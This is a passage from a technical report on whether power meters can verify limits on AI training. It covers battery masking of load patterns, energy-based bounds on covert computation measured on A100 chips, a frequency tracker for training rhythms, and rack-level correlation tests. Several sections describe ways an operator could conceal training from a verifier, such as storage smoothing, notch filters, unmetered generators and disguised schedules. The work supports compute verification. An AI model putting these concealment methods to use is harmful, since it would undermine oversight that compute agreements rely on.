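Leakage falls quickly as the battery grows. For the same 0-or-1 demand, the formula gives 0.31 bit with two units of storage and 0.21 bit with three. *Increasing Smart Meter Privacy Through Energy Harvesting and Storage Devices* (Tan, Gündüz and Poor, 2013) found numerically that six units bring it below 0.1 bit, after which each extra unit reduces leakage by less. In an example from Li and colleagues, six identical appliances are each switched on half the time. The demand carries about 2.3 bits per reading, and a battery that can run five appliances for one step cuts the leakage to 0.46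 bit.

These results assume independent demand, which is unrealistic for a data center. *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel* (Arrieta and Esnaola, 2017) avoids that assumption. In its scheme, the home takes either no power or its maximum power for a whole block of readings, then chooses again. Each block reveals at most one bit and can last about as long as a full battery could supply the peak load.

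For a load of up to 100 MW and a 200 MWh battery, a block could last two hours, so the meter would reveal at most 12 bits a day. More frequent readings wouldn't reveal more, because all the readings within a block are the same. This assumes a lossless battery with a 100 MW converter. The operator must also know at the start of each block whether the load will use more energy than the battery holds, which is easier for someone who schedules computing jobs than for a household.

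Twelve bits a day is very little, but it could be enough for a verifier who needs the answer to one yes-or-no question. The leakage rate doesn't measure how useful those bits are.

### Where the household theory stops applying

Periodic demand causes the most trouble. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real demand follows regular patterns, but they leave out the predictable part because it doesn't affect privacy. A verifier, however, may only need to know whether a regular pattern exists. A load that repeats the same cycle forever adds no new uncertainty, so its leakage rate is zero even without a battery and with every cycle visible on the meter. A low leakage rate therefore doesn't show that an operator has hidden its training. Finding a faint rhythm in the readings is a signal detection problem, which comes up with grid-side and facility meters.

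During training, power at one moment is also a good predictor of power at the next. Li and colleagues extend their theory to demand that depends on the previous step, but finding the best rule then requires numerical optimisation. They only consider rules that react to demand as it occurs, so an operator who planned the work could do better.

The theory makes two other assumptions that favor the operator. It treats the battery as lossless, and the basic models let the battery charge or discharge completely within one step. Tan and colleagues say that they leave out charging rates. Giaconi and colleagues limit the power a battery can deliver, and they cite a result that relaxing this limit never increases leakage. A battery with a real converter will usually hide less than the theory allows, as in the previous section's example with a 10 MW converter.

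### What storage cannot remove

Arrieta and Esnaola also prove that some loads defeat every possible control rule. Suppose the 100 MW load runs at full power for three hours or stays off for three hours. The two possibilities differ by 300 MWh, and the battery can make up only 200 MWh of that, so the meter always shows which of them happened. The same reasoning applies to any load. Over a period of any length, the power balance from the previous section adds up to

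E_meter = E_load + E_loss + (S_end − S_start)

The last term is the change in the battery's charge, which cannot exceed the battery's capacity, whether the period is an hour or a year.

A steady 100 MW load uses 2,400 MWh in a day. If a 200 MWh battery starts the day full and ends it empty, and losses are ignored, the meter records only 2,200 MWh. A verifier who doesn't know the battery's charge could overestimate or underestimate the load's energy by up to 8.3%. Over 30 days the load uses 72,000 MWh, and the same battery can still hide at most 200 MWh, or 0.28%, which is equal to two hours of full operation. This limit is the same for any period because the operator has to recharge the battery before using it again, and the meter records the recharging.

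The next table compares this with other sources of energy behind the meter. All the entries are calculated. The rack batteries have the same ratio of capacity to load as the Stanford prototype.

| Behind the meter of a 100 MW load | Energy available | Largest error over a day | Largest error over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site battery | 200 MWh | 8.3% | 0.28% |
| Rack batteries | 74 MWh | 3.1% | 0.10% |
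| GB300 power-supply capacitors | About 1 kWh | Negligible | Negligible |
| Unmetered 10 MW generator | 10 MWh every hour | 10% | 10% |

Capacitors that hide fast changes in power well have almost no effect on the daily energy total. Rack batteries affect it more, whether it is measured at a facility meter or a grid-side one.

Losses, unlike stored energy, accumulate over time. The previous section estimated that flattening a one-second cycle might waste 0.7 MW at a 100 MW site. Over 30 days, that is about 500 MWh, more than twice the capacity of the site battery. If the verifier has to accept the operator's figure for losses, measuring over a longer period doesn't reduce the error. Calibration errors also accumulate. A meter that reads 0.5% low misses 360 MWh in 30 days. After a few weeks, the battery's capacity is probably no longer the main source of uncertainty.

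### Generators and feeds that bypass the meter

The energy balance works only if the meter records all incoming energy, and a grid-side meter misses on-site generation. A 10 MW gas turbine running continuously supplies 7,200 MWh in 30 days, which is 36 times the battery's capacity and a tenth of what the load uses. An unmetered cable from a neighbouring site would have the same effect. Measuring for longer doesn't reduce the error in either case.

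Generation also helps conceal the pattern of use. In the 0-or-1 example with a one-unit battery, Tan and colleagues add a generator that produces a unit at random in 40% of the steps. The lowest leakage rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.12 bit. If the generator produces a unit in every step, the home never buys electricity, so the meter reveals nothing. However, some of the generated energy is wasted because it arrives when the load doesn't need it and the battery is already full.

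Measuring the generator's output corrects only the energy total. Giaconi and colleagues prove that with an unlimited battery, a utility that knows exactly how much a home generates can learn no more about the home's pattern of use than one that doesn't. With a battery of limited size, a meter on the generator does restore the energy balance. A facility meter downstream of the generators would also count their output, provided no other supply connected downstream of the meter. The verifier would have to inspect the site to establish that, since the readings alone can't rule out a hidden cable. Comparing totals from several meters can also help reveal tampering, as later sections explain.

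### From energy to hidden computation

Even if the verifier knows exactly how much energy the chips used, it doesn't know how many operations they performed, because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues quantify this uncertainty with β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period if it spent all its time on the declared type of work. This β is unrelated to the constant β in the Stanford rack filter. They take the declared work as given and calculate how much other work could have run alongside it.

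The derivation begins by splitting the energy total into three parts:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_cov × C_cov + E₀

C_dec is the number of declared operations, and C_cov is the number of covert (hidden) ones. Each r is the average energy per operation of that type, and E₀ is the overhead energy.

Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm only when the total is too high for an honest operator. The highest honest total comes from declared work at its most expensive and overhead at its maximum:

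E ≤ r_hi × C_dec + E₀,hi

An operator can stay below this limit by running the declared work as cheaply as possible, at r_lo, and keeping the overhead at its minimum. It can then spend the energy it saved on hidden operations, which it also makes as cheap as possible. The most it can hide is

C_cov = [ (r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE₀ ] / r_cov

where ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead, and r_cov now stands for the lowest cost of a hidden operation. Dividing by C_max, the machine's capacity for declared work, gives

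β_energy(h) = h × (r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov × C_max)

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up.

The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time. If hidden operations can run γ times as fast as declared ones, there is time for at most (1 − h) × γ of hidden work. The bound β(h) is the lower of the energy and time limits. Declaring more work loosens the energy limit but leaves less time on the chips. Since the operator chooses h, the verifier has to assume the value that allows the most hidden work.

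Measuring for longer doesn't improve this bound, because the overhead energy and the machine's capacity both grow in proportion to the length of the period and their ratio stays the same. Uncertainty about how much energy an operation uses therefore hides a fixed share of the work, unlike a battery, which hides a fixed amount of energy however long the period is.

### Measurements on A100 chips

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. The test workload was matrix multiplication, the most common operation in AI models, and the declared work used 16-bit floating-point numbers. Each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the values that the chip multiplied. Zeros used the least energy because few transistors switch. A pattern designed to flip every bit at each step was among those that used the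 most.

The overhead was 62.9 W on a cold card and 96.2 W immediately after heavy computing. With a 5% measurement error allowed in each direction, this range is 41.2 W wide. To find how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers added increasing amounts of 8-bit integer multiplication to a fixed ten-second window and measured the rise in energy. Each extra operation used 0.53 picojoules, and they adopted the lower confidence limit of 0.51. The A100's published top speed for this format is twice its top speed for 16-bit numbers, so γ is 2.

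With these values, β_energy is about 2.14h + 0.26, which equals the time limit of 1.16 at h = 0.42. In this worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and hidden work could run at double speed for the remaining 58% of the time. If the declared work takes up more than 42%, the energy total rules out no hidden work beyond what the chip's top speed already rules out.

The 1.16 figure applies when the verifier has already confirmed the number format of the declared work. Across all the formats tested, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules.

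The bound may be too pessimistic because it takes the worst value of each quantity separately, and a single schedule might not reach them all. To see how much a real schedule could hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on an A100. The honest run performed a set number of declared operations on values that take more energy to process, then sat idle until ten seconds had passed. The cheating run performed the same number on values that take less energy and used the energy it saved for hidden 8-bit work. When declared work took up 21.6% of capacity, the cheating run hid work equal to 41% of capacity and still passed the energy test, though its highest reading was less than 1% below the alarm level. The bound at that point is 72%.

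So the true worst case for this chip, with the number format checked, is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is large, but the hidden operations in that test used only about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. In a separate experiment, operations in part of a real language model used around five times as much. At that rate, the same energy would be enough for hidden work equal to roughly 9% of capacity (calculated from the two results). The demonstration shows that an energy test can miss many operations, but it doesn't show that an operator could have used them to train a model.

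### What each extra condition contributes

Kimpson and colleagues then add conditions one at a time. Some require the verifier to have more access, and others are assumptions about what the operator would want to hide. Each row below includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| Condition added | What changes | β in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work checked | Declared cost lies between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
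| Clock speed and memory use observed | Removes two causes of varying cost | No figure given |
| Declared work re-run on the verifier's own hardware | Uncertainty in declared cost falls to an assumed 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work assumed to resemble the measured parts of a language model | Lowest hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| Overhead limited to that of a card already in use | Overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

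Re-running the declared work helps because the verifier can use the same data and measure how much energy the work uses. An operator serving a real model can't replace its users' requests with zeros. But the verifier also needs to know the clock speed, because a chip's voltage rises and falls with its clock speed and the energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage. Otherwise, β stays near 1 even if the verifier re-runs everything. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for reading or fixing the clock speed is ready for use, but suggest that an antenna beside the rack might eventually do it.

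The result is also sensitive to differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. Cards of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, which would put β at 0.29 to 0.32. If hardware differences left an uncertainty of 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

β falls from 0.34 to 0.071 because of an assumption about the hidden work, and the verifier gains no new access. The language-model measurement used one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, in two configurations with real text. Other useful work might use less energy. Assuming instead that the operator would need 16-bit numbers to train a frontier model lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work. This assumption seems easier to defend but gives a much weaker limit.

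When β is 0.059, overhead accounts for about 70% of what remains. If the verifier could measure overhead directly through a trusted channel at the site, β would fall to 0.030. Even 0.059 is considerable at a large site, because if it applied to every chip, it would equal nearly two days of the site's capacity in each 30-day period.

### Adding the battery back

Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter and don't include storage. A rough calculation of what a battery would add assumes that each chip accounts for 400 W of the 100 MW load and that the verifier knows nothing about the charge of the 200 MWh battery. The verifier must allow for an honest site filling its battery during the period and a concealing site emptying its own, so the uncertainty is twice the capacity. Over one day, this adds about 67 W per chip to the overhead range, which raises the 1.16 figure to 1.36 and the 0.059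 figure to 0.14. Over 30 days, it adds only 2.2 W per chip, and the figures become about 1.17 and 0.062.

For a verifier with little access, the battery hardly affects how much computation a monthly energy total can rule out, because variation in the energy used per operation matters far more. The battery becomes important when the verifier has removed most of the other uncertainty and wants an answer within a day or so. Even then, knowing the battery's charge at the start and end of the period would remove most of its effect.

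One chip's results may not apply to a whole site. Kimpson and colleagues leave the case of many chips open, because an operator can choose how to divide declared and hidden work among them. They also couldn't control the A100's clock, and they read its energy from the chip's own counter. An inspector would use an external meter, which would also measure cooling and conversion losses and so make β larger. Newer chips may give different values.

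The analysis also uses only total energy, not how power changed over time. If the energy per operation and the overhead could vary freely from moment to moment, a verifier would learn nothing more about the amount of computation from a detailed power record. Real chips can't vary that freely, so a verifier who modelled their limits could probably get a tighter bound from frequent readings.

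## What grid-side and facility meters reveal

A data center can hide a lot of computation within its total energy use, so a verifier with a meter at the edge of the site also needs to look at how power changes from moment to moment. Utilities already measure power there. Whether their instruments can show training depends mostly on how often they take a reading, because tracking a repeating change in power requires more than two readings per cycle.

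### Instruments that utilities already have

Household billing meters add up energy over many minutes, so they can't show a cycle that lasts one second.

Grid control rooms use a telemetry system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI, 2020) says these systems report every four to six seconds, while ISO Newswire's *Synchrophasor technology data helping to ensure grid reliability* gives two to ten seconds for New England. A load with a 1 Hz rhythm completes several cycles between readings, so the readings would land at arbitrary points in the cycle and nobody could recover the rhythm from them.

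Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are much faster. They measure values such as voltage and power and stamp each reading with the time from a shared clock, so engineers can line up readings from distant places. NASPI gives their rate as 30 to 60 readings per second, and Bonneville Power Administration's *BPA leads the nation with its use of synchrophasor technology* (2016) gives up to 120. ISO Newswire describes abnormal oscillations in New England that appeared in PMU data but not in SCADA data. Some substations also have disturbance recorders that take up to 24,000 samples per second but keep data only on specific events.

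| Instrument | How often it records | Could it show a 1 Hz rhythm? |
|---|---|---|
| Household billing meter | Every 15 or 30 minutes | No |
| SCADA telemetry | Every 2 to 10 seconds | No |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 to 120 times per second | Yes |
| Disturbance recorder | Up to 24,000 times per second | Yes, but only during the events it saves |

PMUs have already detected oscillations from data centers. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review not yet peer-reviewed, describes a year of PMU records from Dominion, an electric utility in Virginia. The records showed a data center load cycling at about 0.40 Hz, which engineers had at first mistaken for a grid stability problem. Dominion also found an oscillation at about 14.7 Hz, and the data center's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units had caused it. Cheerla describes an episode of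 about two hours, while Mughees and colleagues say the behaviour persisted over several months.

However, a PMU belongs to the utility and sits where the utility needs it. Several data center campuses drew power from the substations where Dominion saw the 14.7 Hz oscillation, so the utility had to work out which campus was responsible. A verifier would want an instrument on the site's own connection. PMUs that report 30 or 60 times per second are also too slow to capture some of the faster power fluctuations. If communication phases repeat at 20 to 40 Hz, as Mughees and colleagues suggest, the verifier would need a PMU that reports 120 times per second.

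Grid companies have their own reasons to install such instruments. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, limits the periodic part of a large site's power to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz, and to 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. The utility checks compliance in steps of 0.1 Hz. Fuller's *Emerging Performance Requirements* explains that slower swings can excite oscillations across whole regions of the grid, and that faster ones match the frequencies at which generator shafts twist. A perfectly regular 100 MW training run with a 30% drop in power would produce a swing of about 17 MW at 1 Hz (calculated), so its operator would have to smooth it. But a swing of nearly 10 MW would still comply, and a decent meter could detect it.

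### The simulated data center

Recognising training in such readings is harder than looking for a peak at 1 Hz, because the rhythm of a real run drifts. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow every iteration for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector to follow this drift, but tested it only on simulated power readings.

Their simulation starts from Ko and Zhu's model of training, in which each run has a base frequency f₀ between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Iteration i lasts

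T_i = 1 / [f₀ · g_i · (1 + ξ_i)]

where ξ_i is random jitter of about 10%, drawn afresh for each iteration, and g_i is a slow drift that Kimpson and colleagues added. The drift wanders away from 1 and gradually returns, over roughly 50 iterations. They varied its typical size from zero up to 1.5 Hz, which is as large as the highest base frequency.

One large training run takes up 90% of the simulated data center's peak power. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The comparison is a simulated compliant site with the same eight small jobs, but with serving in place of the large training run. The detector therefore has to find one strong rhythm among several weak ones that a compliant site is also allowed to have.

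In the simulation of serving that Kimpson and colleagues built, power varies randomly at all frequencies between 0.1 and 4 Hz, the size of the variation changes slowly with the mix of requests, and power pulses briefly when new prompts arrive. They deliberately made these fluctuations large. In the frequency range that the detector searches, the simulated serving load varies more than the training load but has no single dominant frequency. Serving at a real site is probably quieter, because the simulation includes only one copy of the AI model.

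The simulated meter takes 20 readings per second for five minutes, with random noise of about 0.5% of the average reading. In the basic version, nothing between the chips and the meter changes the power. This is reasonable for a site without smoothing because, as Cheerla notes, ordinary power supplies spread a sudden change in load over roughly 50 milliseconds, which barely affects a one-second cycle.

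### Following the line

The detector first turns the readings into a spectrogram, a chart of how strongly power varies at each frequency over time. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates the strength of the variation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. A steady rhythm appears as a bright horizontal line, and a drifting one as a line that bends.

The detector then compares each point on the chart with the rest of its frame:

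L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

S(k, j) is the spectral power at frequency k in frame j, and M(j) is the median over all 23 frequencies in that frame. A frequency with 20 times the median power scores about 3. Because each frame has its own median, a general rise or fall in the site's variability doesn't affect the score.

The last step looks for the path across the chart, one frequency per frame, that collects the highest total score. Every jump from one frequency to the next costs a penalty, since a real training rhythm rarely leaps around. The final score is

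V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ · Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ]

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the path's frequency in frame j, and λ is the penalty, set to 1 for each step of 0.0625 Hz. There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but a standard method called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Engineers have used similar trackers to follow submarines by the sound of their machinery, and astronomers use them to search for faint gravitational waves.

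A best path exists even in pure noise, so the verifier needs a threshold score. Kimpson and colleagues used the score that 1% of simulated compliant traces exceeded, which was about 0.91. One example serving trace scored 0.73. At a real site, the verifier would have to set the threshold from the site's own readings. It could use periods known to be free of training, though confirming that would require another form of inspection, or it could generate artificial comparison traces from each recording.

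When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected every run with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of the runs that didn't drift but only 23% at a drift of 0.4 Hz. An idealised test, given the exact average spectra of both kinds of load, found every run, so the few that the tracker missed were detectable in principle.

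The search range is a bigger limitation. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts training oscillations at 0.2 to 3 Hz, which is wider than the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. A verifier can widen the search, but higher frequencies need a faster meter and lower ones need longer frames. A rhythm that repeats every 22 seconds would need frames of nearly two minutes (calculated) to fit in as many cycles as the current design does at 0.3 Hz.

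### The slowest meter that works

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the test with slower meters and longer averaging. The tracker's detection rate stayed at about 90% or higher as long as the meter took at least two readings per second and averaged each one over no more than half a second. The rate fell to 33% with one reading per second, and to 32% with 20 readings per second when each was averaged over one second.

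The averaging result follows from a formula. A meter that averages over a window of length τ_m multiplies a swing at frequency f by

|sin(π f τ_m) / (π f τ_m)|

Averaging a 1 Hz power swing over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, while averaging over one second removes it entirely because every window contains exactly one full cycle. Slower swings partly remain, which is probably why detection didn't fall to 1%. Taking the averaged readings more often doesn't restore what was removed.

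Two readings per second may be too few for a meter that filters out fast variation before sampling, as many real meters do. In theory, a meter at that rate can only represent rhythms slower than 1 Hz, and half of the simulated training runs had faster ones. The tracker still found these rhythms because they appeared in the readings at a false, lower frequency. The filters are meant to prevent this effect, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search range.

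These are modest requirements. A PMU takes readings far more often than the detector needs. SCADA telemetry and the one-second averages logged from Meta's racks are too slow, so a site could have thousands of meters without having one that meets the specification.

### Watching for a day

At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, a compliant site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. The verifier needs a way to combine the results from these windows into one decision.

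Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated compliant windows. If p is the share of these that score at least as high (counting the new window itself), the window contributes a factor of

e = 1 / (2√p)

The verifier multiplies these factors as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An unremarkable window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.71. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise the alarm. An unconcealed run could therefore set it off within ten minutes (calculated).

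In theory, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a compliant site stays below one in 1,000 no matter how long the verifier watches, if the site's windows are independent. In the simulation, three of 2,000 compliant sites set off an alarm within a day. Windows at a real site might be less independent, such as when the same permitted job runs for weeks.

This test matters most against an operator who alters the training schedule to blur the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. The strongest disguise they found, a variant outside that set, hid training in 73% of windows. Over a full day, the combined test caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, 44% of them within the first hour. Running the test for longer would not have caught most of the remaining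 13%.

That disguise made training less effective, though it didn't slow the chips down. A small language model, with 30 million parameters, needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more with training settings tuned separately for each schedule. The extra computation would also keep the chips busy for longer, giving the verifier more time to notice by other means. Nobody knows whether the largest models would need a similar increase, or whether a better disguise exists.

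### What storage does to the detector

An operator with a battery has no need to alter the schedule. It can smooth the power instead, at no cost to training.

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker against a notch, a kind of smoothing that removes only one band of frequencies. Some power networks do this naturally, and a battery could be controlled to do it. A notch that removed half the swing at its centre made almost no difference. Notches that removed 90% to 100% of the swing, centred at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, reduced detection to between 0.45 and 0.63. Even the deepest notch didn't hide every run, probably because many runs had rhythms away from its centre.

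A notch is effective for its size because it weakens the training line but not the rest of the chart, which the tracker uses for comparison. By contrast, most power smoothing acts like a low-pass filter, which weakens nearby frequencies almost equally. If it shrinks the training rhythm to 2% of its original size, it also shrinks the random variation around it to about 2%, so the line stands out as clearly as before. Detection then fails only when the main source of noise is something the filter doesn't weaken, such as the meter's own noise or other loads connected upstream of the storage.

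Kimpson and colleagues don't report detection rates for low-pass filters, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much smoothing would reduce the training line to the level of the meter noise. The estimate is this report's, not theirs. They state that the random variation in the simulated training load has about 1,000 times the spectral power of the meter noise. Spectral power is proportional to the square of a swing's size, so the two become equal when smoothing shrinks the swings by a factor of about 32. For a 1 Hz rhythm, a simple filter does that with a time constant of 5 seconds. The model's settings also imply that the training line has roughly 25 times the spectral power of the random variation around it. Reducing the line to the level of the meter noise would therefore require shrinking the swings by a factor of about 160, with a time constant of about 25 seconds.

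On this estimate, the tracker would probably still detect training behind a filter with a 10-second time constant, like the Stanford rack prototype. Behind a 30-second filter, it would probably miss the training in a five-minute window. The 0.5% noise level was only illustrative. A meter with a tenth of that noise would raise the limits to time constants of about 50 and 250 seconds, though a large site battery could provide even that much smoothing.

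Loads that bypass the storage are harder to deal with, because a better meter records them just as accurately. If serving machines outside the 10-second filter used 5% of the site's power, their fluctuations would have about five times the spectral power of the training line that remained after filtering. This is also an estimate, and it uses the paper's deliberately noisy model of serving. The fluctuations would hide the training rhythm, which would have stayed visible with the filter alone.

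Smoothing could also cause false alarms. A low-pass filter weakens fast variation more than slow variation, so a serving load with even spectral power across the search range would, after filtering, have about ten times as much at 0.3 Hz as at 1 Hz. The tracker would follow the bottom edge of the chart and give a score of about 2 (calculated), well above the threshold of 0.91. A verifier would have to correct for the filter's slope or set a new threshold using smoothed readings from the same site.

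Kimpson and colleagues state that storage large enough to flatten the load completely would erase the signal, but they did not model this case. Their headline detection rates apply to sites without such storage.

### Grid side or facility side

When a site's only smoothing comes from a large battery near the grid connection, whether the tracker works depends on which meter supplies its data. With data from a facility meter, it can work as well as it would without the battery.

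Grid rules make the difference between grid-side and facility meters more likely to matter. Southern Company limits variation in power at the point of connection but not further inside the site, so operators have a reason to smooth the power that a grid-side meter records. If an operator complies by putting storage in the racks, however, both meters record smoothed power, and the verifier gains nothing by switching from one to the other.

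Cheerla notes that a switch to backup power can also produce the same reading on a grid-side meter as a cut in workload. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led data centers to move about 3,800 MW of load to backup supplies, according to Cheerla. From the grid, this looks like a sudden stop in consumption, although the machines are still running. Once a site has started its generators, it typically can't return to the grid for 20 to 30 minutes. A facility meter downstream of the UPS and the generators would keep recording the load throughout.

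A facility meter also has less unrelated equipment behind it than a grid-side meter, and it doesn't register the variation that a battery adds when it sells services to the grid. If the verifier meters each hall separately, each meter covers fewer jobs. Kimpson and colleagues tested their tracker on runs that made up as little as 20% of the simulated site's peak power, and it detected all of them. But the rest of the power went to other training and fine-tuning, which have rhythms of their own, so the result doesn't show that the tracker could find a small run inside a large serving load. In a separate test on a training run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work, three more elaborate classifiers each detected the run every time.

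### Loads that look like training

The tracker responds to any persistent rhythm in its search range, including rhythms that don't come from training. Kimpson and colleagues tested the same three classifiers on five simulated loads that were not training, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, a power controller that switches back and forth, and a server that receives requests at regular intervals. The classifiers used up to eight features of each trace and separated ordinary serving from training perfectly, but they labelled at least 97% of the traces from each of these five loads as training.

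More sophisticated analysis won't solve this. One of the five loads was a decoy that carried out every step of training and then discarded the result. It draws power exactly as training does, so no method that uses only power readings can tell the two apart. An operator concealing its workload has no reason to run this decoy, but a compliant one might well run a periodic workload, such as bulk processing of stored requests.

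The hardware can also add rhythms to the power draw. On a single A100, the researchers measured a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. They expect it to matter less at a large site because the cards' controllers aren't synchronised. With 10,000 cards, it would grow about 100-fold, while the rhythm of synchronous training would grow 10,000-fold.

The 0.40 Hz rhythm that Dominion recorded shows how ambiguous a real case could be. It lies within the tracker's search range, but it also matches the frequency of the A100's power controller. In Ko and Zhu's model, it is too slow for full-scale training but within the range for fine-tuning. Dominion's engineers attributed it to the workload, but that does not establish whether an agreement would have allowed that work.

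Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of rhythms to ignore at each data center, much as gravitational-wave astronomers catalogue the rhythms their own instruments produce and ignore any signal that matches. The verifier would need access to the site's hardware to compile the list, and an operator who knew its contents could shift the rhythm of its training to an ignored frequency. The tracker would also flag permitted fine-tuning, and energy totals are too imprecise to show reliably how large a flagged job is. An alarm therefore makes more sense as a reason to inspect the site than as proof of a violation.

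### The missing measurements

No one has published a test of this detector on the power supply of a working AI data center. The lack of power measurements from serving matters as much as the lack of measurements from training, because the serving model determines the detector's threshold and therefore its false-alarm rate. If real serving power is more rhythmic than modeled, the false-alarm rate will be higher than the estimated 1%.

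Kimpson and colleagues could measure only a single A100, which is a poor substitute for a group of cards working together. A single card never has to wait for others, and the power of the one they measured varied by only about 0.4% over each iteration.

Public data from larger systems are starting to appear. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded training, fine-tuning and serving on servers with four H100 GPUs each, using up to 16 servers for a single training or fine-tuning job. They took ten readings per second, fast enough to show a 1 Hz rhythm. The released data could provide a first check on the serving model. But the readings came from sensors inside the machines, and they used a model to scale the readings up to a whole facility. They describe one published trace from a large training site as lasting only a few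 minutes and lacking absolute power values.

Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centers behave as electrical loads and found no case in which a model of a specific facility had correctly predicted a new, independently measured disturbance. This suggests caution about a detector tried only on simulated sites, although the review concerned grid faults rather than training rhythms, and Cheerla alone judged the evidence. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record multi-GPU training with an external meter but don't yet have the hardware.

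## What meters at the rack and on the battery reveal

A meter on the supply to a rack is downstream of any site battery, so it records the training pulses in full unless the rack has its own energy storage or software fills the dips in power. Ardestani and colleagues report that such software completely removed the pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster at Meta.

### Fewer loads behind each meter

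Nearly all the power measured by a rack meter goes to computing equipment. In Meta's design, the liquid-cooling machinery has its own racks, and the power budget for a compute rack allows only 289 W of about 53 kW for fans.

This matters most for small runs. Suppose a hidden run uses eight 130 kW racks at a 100 MW site, and the other 760 or so racks serve users. With the 30% swing and one-second cycle used earlier, the run would make the site's power vary by about 0.15 MW (root mean square, a measure of the typical distance from the average). If each serving rack's power varied independently by 40% of its peak, as in Kimpson and colleagues' deliberately noisy serving model, serving would add about 1.4 MW of variation. Both figures are calculated, not measured. A facility meter would therefore probably miss the run, while a meter on any of the eight racks would record only the training.

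Rack meters also have a disadvantage, because a single rack doesn't average out the noise from serving. A large site averages out much of it, since the combined fluctuations of independent copies of a model grow only with the square root of their number. The simulated serving load in the tracker tests has a single copy, so it may resemble a rack more closely than a whole site.

### Comparing racks

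The biggest gain may come from comparing racks. Power draw should vary independently across racks that serve separate copies of a model, while in a synchronous training run it changes across racks within milliseconds, as it did at Meta's site.

A verifier with readings x₁ to x_N from N racks could remove the slow changes from each and then calculate

R = Var(x₁ + … + x_N) / [Var(x₁) + … + Var(x_N)]

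where Var is the variance, the square of the root-mean-square variation. If the racks vary independently, R is close to 1. If they have equal swings and move exactly in step, R equals N. In between, for racks with equal variance, R = 1 + (N − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between pairs of racks. For 16 racks with an average correlation of 0.5, R is 8.5.

There appears to be no published test of this method for detecting training, so its usefulness is an inference, though two sets of measurements support the reasoning. Vercellino and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a job's power grew in proportion to the number of servers, so going from 2 servers to 16 would multiply it by 8. If the servers' power varied independently, it would grow by a factor of only 2.8. Their measurements cover entire jobs, including slow phases such as loading the model, so they don't isolate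 the one-second cycle. The same paper cites a study of cloud data centers by Patel and colleagues, in which training left only about 3% of power capacity unused at its peaks because the servers peaked together. Serving left about 21% unused, even though individual servers had high peaks.

Two separate training jobs could have almost the same rhythm, but they would not stay synchronized. Jobs at 1.00 Hz and 1.01 Hz drift apart by one full cycle every 100 seconds, so their correlation averages out over a five-minute recording. Slowdowns also help identify a job, because an overheating chip in one rack changes the timing in every rack running that job.

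An inspector could also create such a slowdown deliberately. Ardestani and colleagues show that lowering one server's power limit reduces the power drawn by the other servers running the same job, because they spend more time waiting. The inspector could ask the operator to lower the limit in one rack, confirm on the rack meter that its power fell, and see which other racks' power also fell. Meta's engineers studied the effect because it wastes computing time, and using it for inspection is this report's suggestion.

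Comparing racks could also show roughly how large a job is, which the rhythm alone can't. If 200 racks of 72 GPUs move in step, the job probably uses about 14,400 GPUs. This count would help distinguish a permitted fine-tuning job on one or two racks from a large training run. The count would fail if the operator let groups of racks train separately and rarely combined their results. Kimpson and colleagues likewise exclude asynchronous training from their claims.

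Power draw can rise and fall together across racks for other reasons. Serving a single copy of a very large model may take several racks. Meta's power controller also lowers the power limits of many racks at once when a switchboard approaches its capacity. The controller works from seven-second averages, so removing slow changes from the readings should remove most of its effect.

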